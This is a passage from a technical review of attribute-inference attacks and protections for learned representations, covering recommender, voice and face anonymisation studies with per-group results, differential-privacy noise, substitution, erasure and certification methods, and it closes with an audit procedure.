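The experiment closest in method tested a recommender system. In *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders*, Escobedo, Ganhör and colleagues (2024) added a second adversary to the film and music recommender of Ganhör and colleagues so that it would hide age as well as gender. Each adversary receives the whole representation and passes its reversed gradient, multiplied by its own weight, back to the encoder. The researchers tried six values for each weight, 36 combinations in all, on data from 6,040 film viewers and 8,663 music listeners. They then froze each encoder and trained new attackers on its output.

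The table gives the attacker's balanced accuracy for gender and its average error for age, converted to years from the researchers' scales.

| Adversaries in training | Films: gender | Films: age error | Music: gender | Music: age error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8% | 8.7 years | 67.0% | 5.1 years |
| Gender only | 59.1% | 8.7 years | 53.0% | 5.2 years |
| Age only | 69.3% | 10.3 years | 68.0% | 5.2 years |
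| Both, weights that hid gender best | 57.1% | 10.1 years | 52.8% | 5.2 years |
| Both, weights that hid age best | 59.0% | 10.3 years | 53.4% | 5.3 years |

Training against only age or only gender left the other attribute as easy to recover as before. With both adversaries, the film recommender hid each attribute about as well as the single-adversary versions hid one, and its ranking quality fell from 0.627 to about 0.611. An attacker who always guessed the average age would have an error of roughly 10 years. On the music data, the age error barely changed, possibly because listeners' taste there had little to do with their declared age.

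The small advantage of two adversaries over one in hiding gender is not convincing. On films, the difference is two points, but scores varied by more than five points between test splits. The researchers also had many more weight settings to choose from for the two-adversary version.

Each score covers all users together, so the experiment cannot show whether the groups were equally protected. Two separate adversaries also miss information that concerns only the combination of attributes, as with the code that recorded whether sex and race matched. Escobedo and colleagues could have tested for this with the data they had by scoring the gender attacker separately on younger and older users.

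### Gaps in errors across 80 groups

Subramanian and colleagues measured results for combined groups, but they measured a classifier's errors, not how well an attacker recovers an attribute. Neither of the methods they tested uses an adversary. Iterative nullspace projection trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute from R, deletes the direction the classifier relies on, and repeats. The other method limits how far each group's true positive rate, which is the share of hateful tweets the system correctly flags, can differ from the overall rate.

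The researchers applied each method to single attributes such as gender or age, to the 16 full combinations of four attributes, and to all 80 groups defined by one or more of those attributes. They computed the true positive rate for each of the 80 groups on about 5,000 test tweets. The table shows the fairest version of each method that lost no more than 5% of the original performance on a separate validation set.

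| Method and groups it targeted | F1 score | Average gap from the overall rate | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.806 | 0.102 | 0.338 |
| Projection, single attributes | 0.763 | 0.079 | 0.333 |
| Projection, full combinations | 0.785 | 0.083 | 0.312 |
| Projection, all 80 groups | 0.778 | 0.086 | 0.453 |
| Limits, single attributes | 0.777 | 0.048 | 0.230 |
| Limits, full combinations | 0.772 | 0.063 | 0.254 |
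| Limits, all 80 groups | 0.759 | 0.059 | 0.135 |

Projection for all 80 groups narrowed the average gap but widened the largest one from 0.338 to 0.453, so a developer who checked only the average would have seen an improvement. The largest of the 80 gaps is noisy, however, because some groups contain few hateful tweets. The pattern also did not hold when the researchers accepted a 10% loss in performance. At that setting, the same version of projection had a largest gap of 0.199, the lowest of the three.

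On tweets, setting limits for all 80 groups gave the smallest largest gap between groups. Limits on single attributes did better at telling nurses' biographies from surgeons'. Their largest gap was 0.134, compared with 0.170 for limits on every group. These results support testing combined groups, but they do not show that training on every combination always helps.

### Attackers who choose their targets

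Kabir and colleagues measured attribute recovery itself for each group, though their attacker queries a trained classifier and has no representation. When the classifier predicts income and the hidden field is marital status, the attacker finds the most exposed groups by doing the following for each one:

1. Submit every record twice, once marked "married" and once marked "single", and note how confident the classifier is in the person's true income class each time.
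2. Keep only the records that the classifier gets right both times.
3. Plot each record as a point, using the two confidences as coordinates, and fit one line through the high earners and another through the low earners.
4. Measure the angle between the lines.

The lines separate because the classifier predicts high income more confidently for records marked "married" and low income more confidently for records marked "single". A wide angle therefore suggests that marital status and income are closely linked in that group, which makes the attack more accurate.

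Kabir and colleagues used this angle to rank 51 groups defined by state. The ranking closely matched the groups' true order of exposure, with a rank correlation of 0.88 for one attack and 0.91 for another (1 is a perfect match). An attacker who had as many labelled records as the training set, but from a different distribution, ranked the states no better than chance. On Texas hospital records, where the hidden field was sex, the ranking of ten patient groups was almost exactly reversed, with a correlation of −0.93, so it would help only an attacker who knew it was reversed.

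The next table shows how much the ranking improved one of their attacks, which uses only the classifier's answers, not its confidence. The final column shows the results for an attacker who never queries the classifier. This attacker guesses from labelled data that matches the training population and picks its own tenth to target.

| Data | Everyone | Most exposed half | Most exposed tenth | Imputation on its chosen tenth |
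|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census19 | 61.2% | 67.6% | 72.9% | 67.3% |
| Texas hospital records | 61.5% | 66.7% | 69.7% | 66.8% |
| Adult (older census records) | 70.6% | 73.4% | 81.7% | 81.5% |

Targeting raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points, but in the first two datasets the researchers had built the differences between groups into the data. They sampled the census records, for example, so that the correlation between marital status and income grew in steps from 0 in one state to 0.5 in another. Only the Adult records kept their natural differences, and on those records imputation did almost as well as the attack. Most of the Adult gain therefore comes from population patterns that anyone with good data could use, rather than leakage from the classifier.

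When the attacker narrowed the Adult records by occupation, type of work, race and sex together, the classifier contributed more, and the attack reached 86.8% on the chosen tenth, compared with 77.9% for imputation. Imputation reached only about 69% with labelled records from a mismatched population.

Kabir and colleagues also tried to close the gap between groups with an existing defence, which penalises mutual information between the sensitive attribute and the classifier's output. They trained on census records in which marital status was more strongly correlated with income among men (−0.4) than among women (−0.1), so men were more exposed. The penalty closed the gap only when its weight was high enough to badly damage the income predictions.

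They then applied the penalty to the men's records alone. Against an attack that uses the classifier's confidence, this narrowed the gap somewhat with little loss of accuracy, but closing it completely still reduced accuracy considerably. Against the attack that uses only the classifier's answers, any reduction in the gap came with a large loss of accuracy. This is probably because marital status helps predict men's income in those records, so the classifier can hide it only by predicting men's income less well. The researchers' own remedy changes the training data instead.

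They also tested a fairness rule that earlier researchers had used against uneven membership attacks, but it failed to even out attribute inference between men and women.

### Equal error rates for disguised voices

Research on voice disguise has the most measurements by group. The program has to hide who is speaking, rather than a sensitive attribute, while keeping the words and often the emotion intact. The attacker tries to match a disguised recording to other recordings of the same person.

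The attacker uses a speaker verification program, which scores the similarity of each pair of recordings and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but misses more true ones. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the rates of false matches and missed matches are equal. It is 0% if the program separates the pairs perfectly and 50% if it does no better than chance. A program that disguises voices should give the attacker a high equal error rate, whereas a phone that checks its owner's voice needs a low one.

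At an equal error rate of 20%, an attacker misses 20% of true matches and wrongly accepts 20% of pairs from different people. If the scores for both kinds of pair follow bell curves of the same width, a rate of 20% corresponds to an AUC of 0.88, and a rate of 34% to an AUC of 0.72.

Researchers usually compute each group's rate at that group's own threshold. This assumes an attacker who knows which group a speaker belongs to and adjusts the threshold accordingly. An attacker who applied one threshold to everybody would make different mistakes in each group.

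Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026) report the results of the third VoicePrivacy Challenge, a 2024 competition for which 13 teams submitted 36 systems for disguising voices. The attacker had a copy of each system and trained on recordings of 921 speakers that the system had disguised. The test recordings came from 20 women and 20 men.

| System | Equal error rate, women | Equal error rate, men | Average |
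|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 8.8% | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| T17, based on a speech codec | 34% | 20% | 27% |
| T33-2, based on voice conversion | 24% | 37% | 30.5% |

T17 protected women better, while T33-2 protected men better. The challenge ranked systems by their average, which hides this difference. T33-2's average is above the 30% threshold for the second-highest privacy category, but its score for women was only 24%.

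T17 is the system closest to adversarial removal. It uses a codec to separate speech into components, and one module uses gradient reversal to remove traces of the speaker from the melody and rhythm. But the system also replaces the speaker's voice in other ways, so the 14-point gap cannot be attributed to the adversary. The organisers noted that T17 may have broken a rule by computing an average over the whole dataset before disguising individual recordings.

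Whether T17 made protection less equal depends on the measure. The gap between women's and men's rates grew from 8.4 points without a disguise to 14 points with T17. Tomashenko and colleagues also report the gap as a percentage of the average of the two rates, and that percentage fell from 182% to about 52%. The relative gap was large at first because men's voices were so easy to verify.

Five systems protected women and men almost equally, with gaps of less than half a point, and one of these systems averaged above 40%. One of the five, T33-1, came from the same team as T33-2, which had a 13-point gap, and differed from it mainly in how it extracted the words from the speech. Changing one component can therefore remove a gap that large, although with 20 speakers of each sex, a few unusual voices could also account for part of the difference.

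### Equal protection against a weak attacker

Two groups can look equally protected because the attacker performs poorly on both. In *The Impact of Speech Anonymization on Pathology and Its Limits*, Tayebi Arasteh, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2024) disguised recordings of 2,742 German speakers, many of them with speech or voice disorders. Their best method uses signal processing, with no adversary, to shift the resonances of the voice by a random amount. The disguise raised the attacker's equal error rate from 1.25% to 32.26% for adults and from 6.17% to 32.08% for children, so the two groups appeared almost equally protected.

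That attacker was trained only on ordinary speech. The researchers then trained another on disguised recordings as well. Its equal error rate was 8.3% for healthy adults and 14.9% for healthy children. Among patients, the rates were 7.1%, 8.7% and 10.5% for three adult disorders, and 12.0% for children with a cleft lip or palate. On undisguised recordings, the same attacker's rates were 2.7% for healthy adults and 7.4% for healthy children, so the healthy children were harder to identify both before and after the disguise.

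The earlier figures of about 32% include patients as well as healthy speakers, so the two sets of results are not exactly comparable, but the drop is far too large to come from that difference. The VoicePrivacy Challenge systems that protected groups almost equally are better evidence that equal protection is possible, because the attacker there had trained on disguised speech.

### How the attacker and the test set change the result

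*VoxAnon* (Dufour, Magron and Rouvier, 2026) examines how much the choice of speakers affects which group appears exposed. The researchers built a dataset from recordings of celebrities, with roughly equal numbers of speakers in each category of gender, age, accent and pitch. It has 1,000 speakers for training attackers, and a test set in which the attacker compares 50 speakers' disguised recordings with those of 100 known speakers. Each speaker's test and comparison recordings come from different videos, so an attacker cannot rely on a shared topic or background noise.

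They also made unbalanced versions of the training and test sets. The training set was a random sample of speakers. In the test set, they halved the numbers of men, people over 60, speakers with an Indian accent and speakers with high voices. They then ran 16 attacks, testing each of four verification programs on undisguised speech and on speech from three disguising systems.

When the training data was unbalanced and the test data was balanced, men were easier to identify than women in 75% of the attacks. When the same attackers were tested on a set with fewer men, men were harder to identify in 69% of the attacks. The difference nearly disappeared when both the training and test data were balanced, with men easier to identify in 7 of the 16 attacks, harder in 8 and equal to women in one.

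Speakers with an Indian accent were rarely the easiest or hardest group to identify in the balanced test. In the unbalanced test, they were the easiest group in 56% of the attacks, and balanced training raised this to 69%. Dufour and colleagues point out that the balanced training set contained more Indian-accented speakers, so the attackers had learned more about them. A rare accent may also make a person easier to pick out among the candidates. Balancing the data did not help every group, and people over 60 were the hardest to identify slightly more often with balanced training than without it.

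Some differences remained when both sets were balanced. The table gives the equal error rates of each verification program against two of the disguising systems, B4 and B5. B4 regenerates the speech with a language model. B5 compresses the speech into a limited set of codes and then replaces the speaker's voice.

| Attacker | B5: men | B5: women | B4: US accent | B4: English accent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
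| RedimNet | 32.4% | 28.4% | 14.6% | 26.6% |
| ResNet | 32.0% | 30.7% | 19.7% | 29.4% |
| ECAPA-ssl | 29.2% | 29.2% | 14.6% | 23.9% |
| WavLM-ECAPA | 27.7% | 32.8% | 12.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest rate for the group | 27.7% | 28.4% | 12.4% | 23.8% |

Whether women or men appear more exposed under B5 depends on the attack program. An outsider can use whichever program works best on each group, and by that standard the two sexes are almost equally protected. The accent gap remains by the same standard. Speakers with a US accent were the easiest to identify in 10 of the 12 attacks on disguised speech.

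However, each accent group has only 12 or 13 test speakers, and all 12 attacks used the same people. Agreement between the attacks shows that those speakers were easy to identify, but it is weaker evidence about everyone who shares their accent. The equal error rates also have a wide margin of error, because each group has only 120 to 130 recordings to match.

### Disguised faces

*FairDeFace* (Moosavi Khorzooghi, Thota and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods of disguising faces in photographs sorted by race and gender. As in the voice studies, the attacker tries to identify the person. Three of the methods use adversarial networks to generate a replacement face, but their adversary learns to tell generated faces from real ones rather than to predict a sensitive attribute.

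In one of their tests, a disguise succeeds if a face recognition program fails to match the disguised photograph with the original. With ArcFace as the program, pixelation succeeded 93% of the time and DeepPrivacy2, the newest face generator, 76% of the time. Fawkes, which makes changes too small for people to notice, succeeded only 2% of the time. Disguises succeeded less often for Black men than for other groups under four of the seven methods, on both datasets that the researchers used to compare combinations of race and gender.

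The least protected group depended on the recognition program. On one dataset, ArcFace identified disguised Asian people more often than disguised people from other groups under every method except one. With the commercial program Face++, the three face generators protected Asian people best and white people worst. The groups that Face++ recognised most reliably in the original photographs tended to be the hardest to disguise. As with voices, differences between groups measured with one attacker may be due more to that attacker than to the disguise.

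Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues call a method biased if one group's success rate divided by another's falls below a limit, and they tried limits between 0.80 and 0.98. This ratio can mislead when success rates are very high or very low. If a disguise works for 98% of one group and 92% of another, the ratio is 0.94, which passes at a limit of 0.90, yet the second group is exposed four times as often (8% compared with 2%). If a disguise works for 2% of one group and 1% of another, the ratio is 0.5, which fails at every limit they tried, although the disguise protects hardly anyone in either group. Comparing failure rates shows more clearly who is exposed.

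They also tested an attacker who knows the target's race and gender and trains a separate classifier for each combination. This lowered the success rate of most disguises and usually widened the differences between groups. For example, the success rate of a method that replaces random pixels with grey fell from 79% to 73%. Part of the attacker's advantage may come from having fewer candidates to choose from.

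Fawkes and CIAGAN, one of the face generators, must find the face in a photograph before they can disguise it. Fawkes failed to produce a disguised image for 28% of the photographs, and CIAGAN for 15%. Both failed most often for Asian women and Black men. A comparison that counts only the disguised photographs leaves out these failures.

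## Methods that offer stronger or more even protection

Researchers have tried four ways to provide stronger protection than an adversary can. Some add random noise to the representation, some replace adversarial training with a direct calculation, some test each trained encoder against a fixed limit, and some treat groups differently during training. The table shows the scope of each method's guarantee.

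| Method | Attackers the promise covers | People it covers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the representation | All, but only as tightly as ε allows | Each person | Less accurate tasks |
| Swapping each record for another | All, if the custodian calculates the leakage | The population on average | Detail beyond the chosen labels |
| Perfect erasure functions | All, if the custodian knows how the data is distributed | The population on average | Lost detail, and codes that differ in meaning between groups |
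| Certificates | All, if the test adversary is close to the best possible | The population on average | Sometimes no usable encoder |
| Balancing the training data | Only the attacks tested | The groups the custodian chose | A third of the data in one test |
| Group-specific clipping | Membership attackers | Each training record | Up to two points of accuracy |

### Noise in the voice autoencoder

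*Differentially Private Adversarial Auto-Encoder to Protect Gender in Voice Biometrics* adds one layer to an autoencoder that had left speakers' gender almost fully readable, and the new version hides gender much better. The encoder compresses the 192 numbers describing a speaker into a representation R of 64. The new layer sums the absolute values of those 64 numbers. If the sum is above 18.35, the median during training, the layer scales all 64 down by the same factor so that the sum equals 18.35. The absolute differences between any two people's clipped representations therefore add up to at most 36.7.

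The layer then adds Laplace noise to each number. The noise has an average size of 36.7/ε, and its probability falls by a factor of e for each additional 36.7/ε in size. Replacing one person's representation with another's can therefore change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, as ε-local differential privacy requires. The decoder receives only the noisy numbers, so it cannot weaken this limit.

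The researchers could set ε separately for training and for use.

| ε in training | ε in use | Gender AUC | Equal error rate for recognising speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | No noise | Almost 1 | 1.1% |
| 15 | No noise | 0.55 | 8.1% |
| 15 | 15 | 0.50 | About 28% |
| 15 | 35 | 0.55 | About 10% |

Training with noise provided most of the protection, even when the finished system added none. Adding noise only during use cannot replace it. In informal trials, an autoencoder trained without noise lost all meaningful information once the researchers added noise to its output. Training at an ε of 20 protected less, with an AUC of 0.76 when the finished system added no noise and 0.68 when it added noise at an ε of 40.

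A local privacy limit covers every person, so it also holds within every group and among people who share a task label. No method trained against an adversary offers that guarantee. But at an ε of 15, an output may still shift an attacker's odds by a factor of up to about 3.3 million, and at 35 by up to 1.6 quadrillion. The system with the 8.1% error rate adds no noise when it is used, so it has no such limit. Guaranteeing that no attacker exceeds 60% balanced accuracy would require an ε of about 0.4. The noise added to each number would then have an average size of about 90, more than 300 times that of the clipped numbers.

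The case for the method therefore rests on the measured AUCs, and the attacker in those tests had trained only on unprotected embeddings. The AUCs also cover all speakers together, so they do not show whether women and men, or speakers with different accents, got the same protection. A phone that sends a new noisy embedding at every login leaks more each time because the privacy limits add up, so two logins at an ε of 15 allow as much leakage as one at 30.

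Noise can also limit leakage of one attribute more tightly than ε alone suggests. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy for Fairness*, prove that a representation with ε-local differential privacy carries at most ε nats of information about the input. Whatever part of that allowance describes the input beyond the sensitive attribute S is not available for S, so

I(R; S) ≤ ε − I(R; X | S)

They use this to train an encoder without an adversary, making it keep as much information about X beyond S as the noise allows. If ε is 2 and the encoder keeps 1.8 nats beyond S, at most 0.2 nats of a balanced attribute's 0.693 can leak. If ε is 15, the encoder would have to keep more than 14.3 nats beyond S before the formula limited the leak at all. Mutual information is also an average over people, so a low value can hide an exposed minority, whereas the limit set by ε applies to each person.

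### Noise on only part of the representation

*FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) adds noise only to the part of the representation expected to hold the sensitive attribute. It attaches two small trainable modules, called adapters, to a frozen image network. One learns the task and the other learns the sensitive attribute. The system clips the sensitive part, adds Gaussian noise to it and joins it to the task part, and a classifier uses the combined representation to make its decision. Further penalties push the two parts apart and narrow the gap in decisions between groups.

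They trained new attackers on each part separately and on the combination, using photographs of celebrities. The table gives balanced accuracy, where chance is 50%.

| What the attacker receives | Sex, when the task is smiling | Age, when the task is a big nose |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive part without noise | 99.0% | 80.1% |
| Sensitive part with noise | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| Task part alone | 68.6% | 60.4% |
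| Both parts | 51.7% | 53.2% |
| Both parts, attacker with ten hidden layers | 51.1% | 53.6% |
| Both parts, noise averaged over 5 draws | 62.0% | 59.7% |
| Both parts, noise averaged over 50 draws | 92.3% | 76.3% |

The combination includes the task part without any noise, so an attacker who ignores the noisy numbers can identify sex with 68.6% balanced accuracy. The attacker that scored 51.7% on the full combination failed to use this information, probably because the large random numbers drowned out the useful ones during its training. A much deeper network did not fix this, but dropping the noisy half of the input would have.

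The other weakness is that averaging 50 independent draws makes the noise about seven times smaller than in one draw, and sex becomes almost fully readable. A custodian can prevent this by storing one noisy version of each photograph and never drawing another. That doesn't help someone with many photographs in the collection, because each has its own noise and the sensitive part is probably similar in all of them, so the photographs can be averaged instead.

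The method improved fairness, reducing the gap in positive predictions between the sexes from 16.4 to 9.1 points. Its accuracy at predicting smiling was 93.1%, compared with 89.6% for the unprotected network. It gives no differential privacy guarantee, because no finite ε can cover a list of numbers that includes a part without noise.

### Swapping each record for another

*PASS* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) hides an attribute by releasing a different record in place of the original. A network compares each new record with a pool of 4,096 training records set aside for this purpose and assigns each pool record a probability. The system then releases one at random according to those probabilities. To hide gender in recordings of spoken digits, for example, it may replace a recording of a woman saying "one" with a recording of a man saying "one".

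The training has no adversary. Its loss has three parts:

- The substitutes for each value of S should spread evenly over the whole pool. If they do so for both men and women, the two groups have the same distribution of substitutes and nobody can tell them apart.
- The substitute should have the same useful label as the original, such as the digit.
- Each record should have only a few likely substitutes, so that other features of the original survive.

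Chen and colleagues compared substitution with six methods that train against an adversary, and attacked all of them with new classifiers trained on the protected output. An attacker scores 0% if it is no more accurate than always guessing the most common answer, and 100% if it is as accurate as on the original data. On phone motion data, the adversaries used to train the six methods scored between 0% and 18% for gender, but new attackers scored between 56% and 66%. New attackers scored 0% against substitution, which preserved 98% of the activity information by the same measure, compared with 86% to 94% for the other methods.

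On the spoken digits, new attackers scored 0% for gender against substitution and at least 69% against five of the six other methods. The sixth limited them to 13% but kept only 21% of the information about the digit. On photographs of faces, attackers scored 4.9% for sex against substitution and between 83% and 100% against the other methods.

Substitution lost more of the information it was not set up to keep. On faces, 58% of the information about the label "attractive" survived, compared with at least 90% for most of the other methods. On the digits, 28% of the information about the speaker's age survived. When the researchers set the system to hide gender, accent and age but keep the speaker's identity, the attacker still scored 31% for age, and only 40% of the identity information remained.

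A score of 0 also doesn't rule out leakage, because the score depends on plain accuracy, which can miss a leak, as it did with the income flag in the census records. The theorem behind the loss doesn't rule it out either, because it limits a weighted sum of leakage and lost usefulness, and a low total can include some leakage.

The design does allow a much better test. Only 4,096 outputs are possible, and the system knows the probability of each one for each person. A custodian can therefore average those probabilities over the people with S = 1 and over the people with S = 0, and calculate the best possible attacker's advantage directly:

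Adv = ½ · Σ over r of | P(R = r | S = 1) − P(R = r | S = 0) |

No classifier can do better than this figure on the people in the sample. The same calculation works within a group or a task label, but the sample must be much larger than the pool, or chance differences between the two averages will look like leakage.

Zero leakage across the population would not guarantee protection in each group. The loss treats several attributes one at a time, so it would not penalize substitutes that reveal whether a person's sex and race match. Repeated draws for one record reveal more information about it, as they do with noise. The people in the pool also need protection, because the system publishes their real faces or voices. A custodian would need their consent or a pool that is already public.

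### Matching the groups exactly

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* derives formulas, called perfect erasure functions, that hide S completely while keeping as much other information as possible. They assume that the input has finitely many possible values, that no value occurs in both groups, and that the custodian knows how common each value is.

If the values in the two groups have the same frequencies, the method pairs each value in one group with an equally common value in the other. Suppose women's records come in types A, B and C, with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, and men's come in types D, E and F with the same shares. The encoder releases code 1 for A or D, code 2 for B or E, and code 3 for C or F. Each code is equally common among women and men, so it doesn't help anyone guess a person's sex. Someone who knows the person's sex can still recover the exact type from the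 code, so the code keeps as much information as any representation independent of the sensitive attribute can.

Real groups rarely match so neatly. If the men's shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, the encoder has to split type D at random:

| Record type | Share of the group | Code released |
|---|---|---|
| A (women) | 50% | 1 |
| B (women) | 30% | 2 |
| C (women) | 20% | 3 |
| D (men) | 60% | 1 for five in six, 3 for one in six |
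| E (men) | 30% | 2 |
| F (men) | 10% | 3 |

Both groups again have codes in the proportions 50, 30 and 20, so the codes still hide the group perfectly. But code 3 for a man may now mean D or F, and the code no longer shows which. Finding the split that loses the least information is computationally hard in general. The paper uses a fast approximation that comes within 0.53 bits of the best split, and searches for the best proportions for the groups to share.

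The guarantee holds against every attacker who has only R, but it applies to the population as a whole, so the codes could still reveal sex among people over 65 or among people with the same diagnosis. A custodian could build a separate matching for each of these groups if each had enough people to estimate its shares.

Matching frequencies also ignores what the values mean. Code 1 could stand for a collapsed lung in women and a healthy chest in men without changing the amount of information kept. A custodian who has a task in mind should pair values with similar meanings, even if that loses some detail.

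The hardest condition to meet is knowing the distribution. For real embeddings, the researchers had to estimate it from samples with kernel density estimation, which smooths the observed points into a continuous distribution. They removed gender from word vectors and religion from 3,072-dimensional embeddings of online comments. Their method leaked less than the five others they tested and kept about as much information as the other nonlinear ones. But the erasure was no longer perfect, and they measured leakage with a classifier, which can only understate it. Perfect erasure functions are therefore most convincing for data with a few hundred or a few thousand distinct values, such as coded records, where a custodian can count how often each value occurs instead of estimating the distribution.

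### A limit on every later decision

Certificates accept that an encoder will leak something and try to say how much. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, let the custodian choose two numbers: the largest acceptable gap in positive decisions between groups, and the acceptable chance of being wrong. Their procedure then works as follows:

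1. Divide the training data into a large part for learning and a smaller part for testing.
2. Train a variational autoencoder on the large part, with a constraint that steers it towards passing the test.
3. Train a separate adversary on the finished representations to predict S.
4. Apply the adversary to the test part and compare how often it answers "yes" for each group.
5. Calculate an upper confidence limit for the gap, and release the encoder if it is below the chosen maximum.
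6. Otherwise return "No Solution Found". Trying one encoder after another on the same test data until one passed would break the guarantee.

Luo and colleagues limit the gap for every decision rule that anyone could apply to R, including a rule designed to guess S. A limit for only one rule would give very little information about inference, but the largest gap over all rules is exactly the attacker's advantage. A maximum gap of 0.04 therefore also means that no attacker exceeds 52% balanced accuracy, and a maximum of 0.16 means that none exceeds 58%.

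This guarantee is still weaker than a limit on what anyone can infer about a particular person. With a certificate of 0.04, R could still reveal S for every member of a group that makes up 4% of the population. The guarantee also does not cover an attacker who knows the task label.

The guarantee also depends on step 3. The proof requires the best possible adversary, but the researchers use a trained network instead. If that network misses a pattern, the confidence limit applies to the wrong gap, however many people are in the test. For example, a logistic adversary would measure a gap of zero for the code of +1, −1 and 0.

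The experiments used two collections of census records and one of health records, and allowed a 10% chance of failure. Over 20 training runs per setting, the new method stayed within the limit in at least 90% of runs and nearly always found a solution. Each of the six competing methods either broke the limit in at least 10% of runs or predicted less accurately. Several of them, including one trained against an adversary, met the limit on the data used to tune them but broke it on new people. Twenty runs are too few to confirm that the new method's failure rate is at most 10%, because even 20 successes in a row are compatible with a true rate of 14%.

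A custodian could ask for a certificate for each group, but each certificate requires data on many people. Even if the measured gap were exactly zero, certifying a maximum gap of 0.04 for an adversary that predicts "yes" half of the time would require testing it on about 850 people with the attribute and 850 without it. A small minority may not have that many members in the data, in which case the method should return "No Solution Found".

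### Treating groups differently during training

The method of Kabir and colleagues changes the training data, because groups in which the sensitive attribute is strongly correlated with the task label are easier to attack. The custodian measures this correlation in each group, samples records from the other groups until their correlations match the weakest one, and trains on the reduced data.

The table gives the difference in attack accuracy between the most and least exposed groups, for the attack that uses the classifier's confidence.

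| Data and groups | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Census, men and women | 12.5 points | 2.1 points |
| Texas hospital records, men and women | 12.1 points | 0.9 points |
| Census, 51 states | 22.9 points | 10.9 points |
| Texas hospital records, ten patient groups | 17.3 points | 7.3 points |

For men and women, the method used two thirds of the original training data, and the classifiers were about as accurate as before. The gaps closed because the exposed groups became safer. In the most exposed state, the attack's accuracy fell from 73.8% to 62.9%.

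The researchers offer no formal guarantee for the method, citing the complexity of neural networks and the variety of possible attacks. Changing the model's data also leaves real-world relationships intact, so an attacker who knows how marriage and income are related among men can still guess a man's marital status from his income. Balancing the data would probably help an encoder less than a classifier, because the reconstruction error rewards the encoder for keeping S regardless of the labels. After Wang and colleagues balanced their images, their action classifiers still revealed gender, though those networks had no decoder.

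*On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* studies membership attacks on models trained with differential privacy. This training caps the length of each record's gradient and adds noise to the sum, which limits how much any one record can affect the model. The researchers found that groups with larger gradients were easier to attack. Their training method gives each group its own cap, which is lower for groups that contribute more to the updates.

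On handwritten digits, with each digit as a group, the gap in the attacker's advantage was 4.9 points after ordinary training, 3.5 after standard private training and 2.9 with group-specific lengths. Accuracy fell from 95.9% to 94.5% to 92.6%. On the Adult census records, the gap fell from 0.42 to 0.27 to 0.16 points, and accuracy hardly changed. In more than 90% of cases, the better-protected groups lost no protection. The overall limit, with an ε of 10, applies to every training record but not to the representations that the finished network later computes for new patients, so it offers no protection against someone who infers S from them.

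Group-specific settings could carry over to an adversarial autoencoder, where a small group has too little influence instead of too much. In the earlier example, a feature revealed S only for a group that made up 2% of the data, and training kept the feature unless the weight β was above 3.6. If the custodian reweighted D to make this group count for half of it, training would drop the feature at any β above 0.14. Everyone else's representation would lose the feature too, and the adversary would still have only a few members of the group to learn from.

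Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, let the custodian choose, after training, which attributes to hide. Their variational autoencoder reserves one position in R for each sensitive attribute and uses the rest for other information. Training rewards each reserved position for predicting its attribute, and penalises dependence among the reserved positions and between them and the rest. The custodian can then overwrite the sex and age positions with noise for one recipient, and only the race position for another.

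The penalty applies to all the positions together, so in principle it would catch a number that encodes whether sex and race match, which separate adversaries miss. In practice, a classifier trained alongside the encoder estimates the dependence, and like any other adversary, it can miss patterns. The penalty also conflicts with the reserved positions when the attributes are related in the population, as age and marital status are.

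### An audit procedure

None of these methods removes the need to attack the finished system. The experiments point to a procedure that a custodian can apply to any of them:

1. **List everything that will leave the building.** This includes R, the decoder's output, averages over several vectors, and predictions. Test each item separately. List what recipients will already know too, such as diagnoses, ages or first names.
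2. **Split the data by person into four parts.** Use one to train the encoder, one to train attackers, one to choose between them and one for the final measurement. All of a person's records must go into the same part.
3. **Train several kinds of attacker on the protected output.** Include a linear classifier, MLPs of different sizes and at least one method that is not a neural network. Run them on parts of each vector as well as the whole, since an attacker can miss information that sits next to noise.
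4. **Give attackers what a determined recipient could get.** If the system is random, let them average as many draws as a recipient could collect. For each group of interest, train an attacker with plenty of labelled members of that group, and give attackers any other attributes that recipients will know.
5. **Score each group and each task label separately.** Report balanced accuracy and the AUC, next to the score of someone who has the same side knowledge but not R. Include combinations of attributes chosen in advance, and measure utility for the same groups.
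6. **Choose the strongest attacker and find the weakest group on the third part of the data, and report their scores on the fourth.** Put an error bar on every score, calculated by resampling people instead of records.
7. **Compare the upper end of each error bar with a limit set before the test.** If a group is too small for a useful error bar, report its protection as unknown.
8. **Repeat the whole procedure for several training runs.** If the encoder fails and the custodian changes it, the new version needs new people for its final test.

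Step 7 requires a large final test. Suppose the limit is 55% balanced accuracy, half of each group has the attribute, and the representation hides it perfectly. A single group needs about 620 people to have an 80% chance of passing. For an 80% chance that 16 groups all pass, each needs about 1,500 people, or 24,000 in total. Most of the experiments on adversarial encoders had enough people to test protection on average, but not for every combination of race, sex and age.
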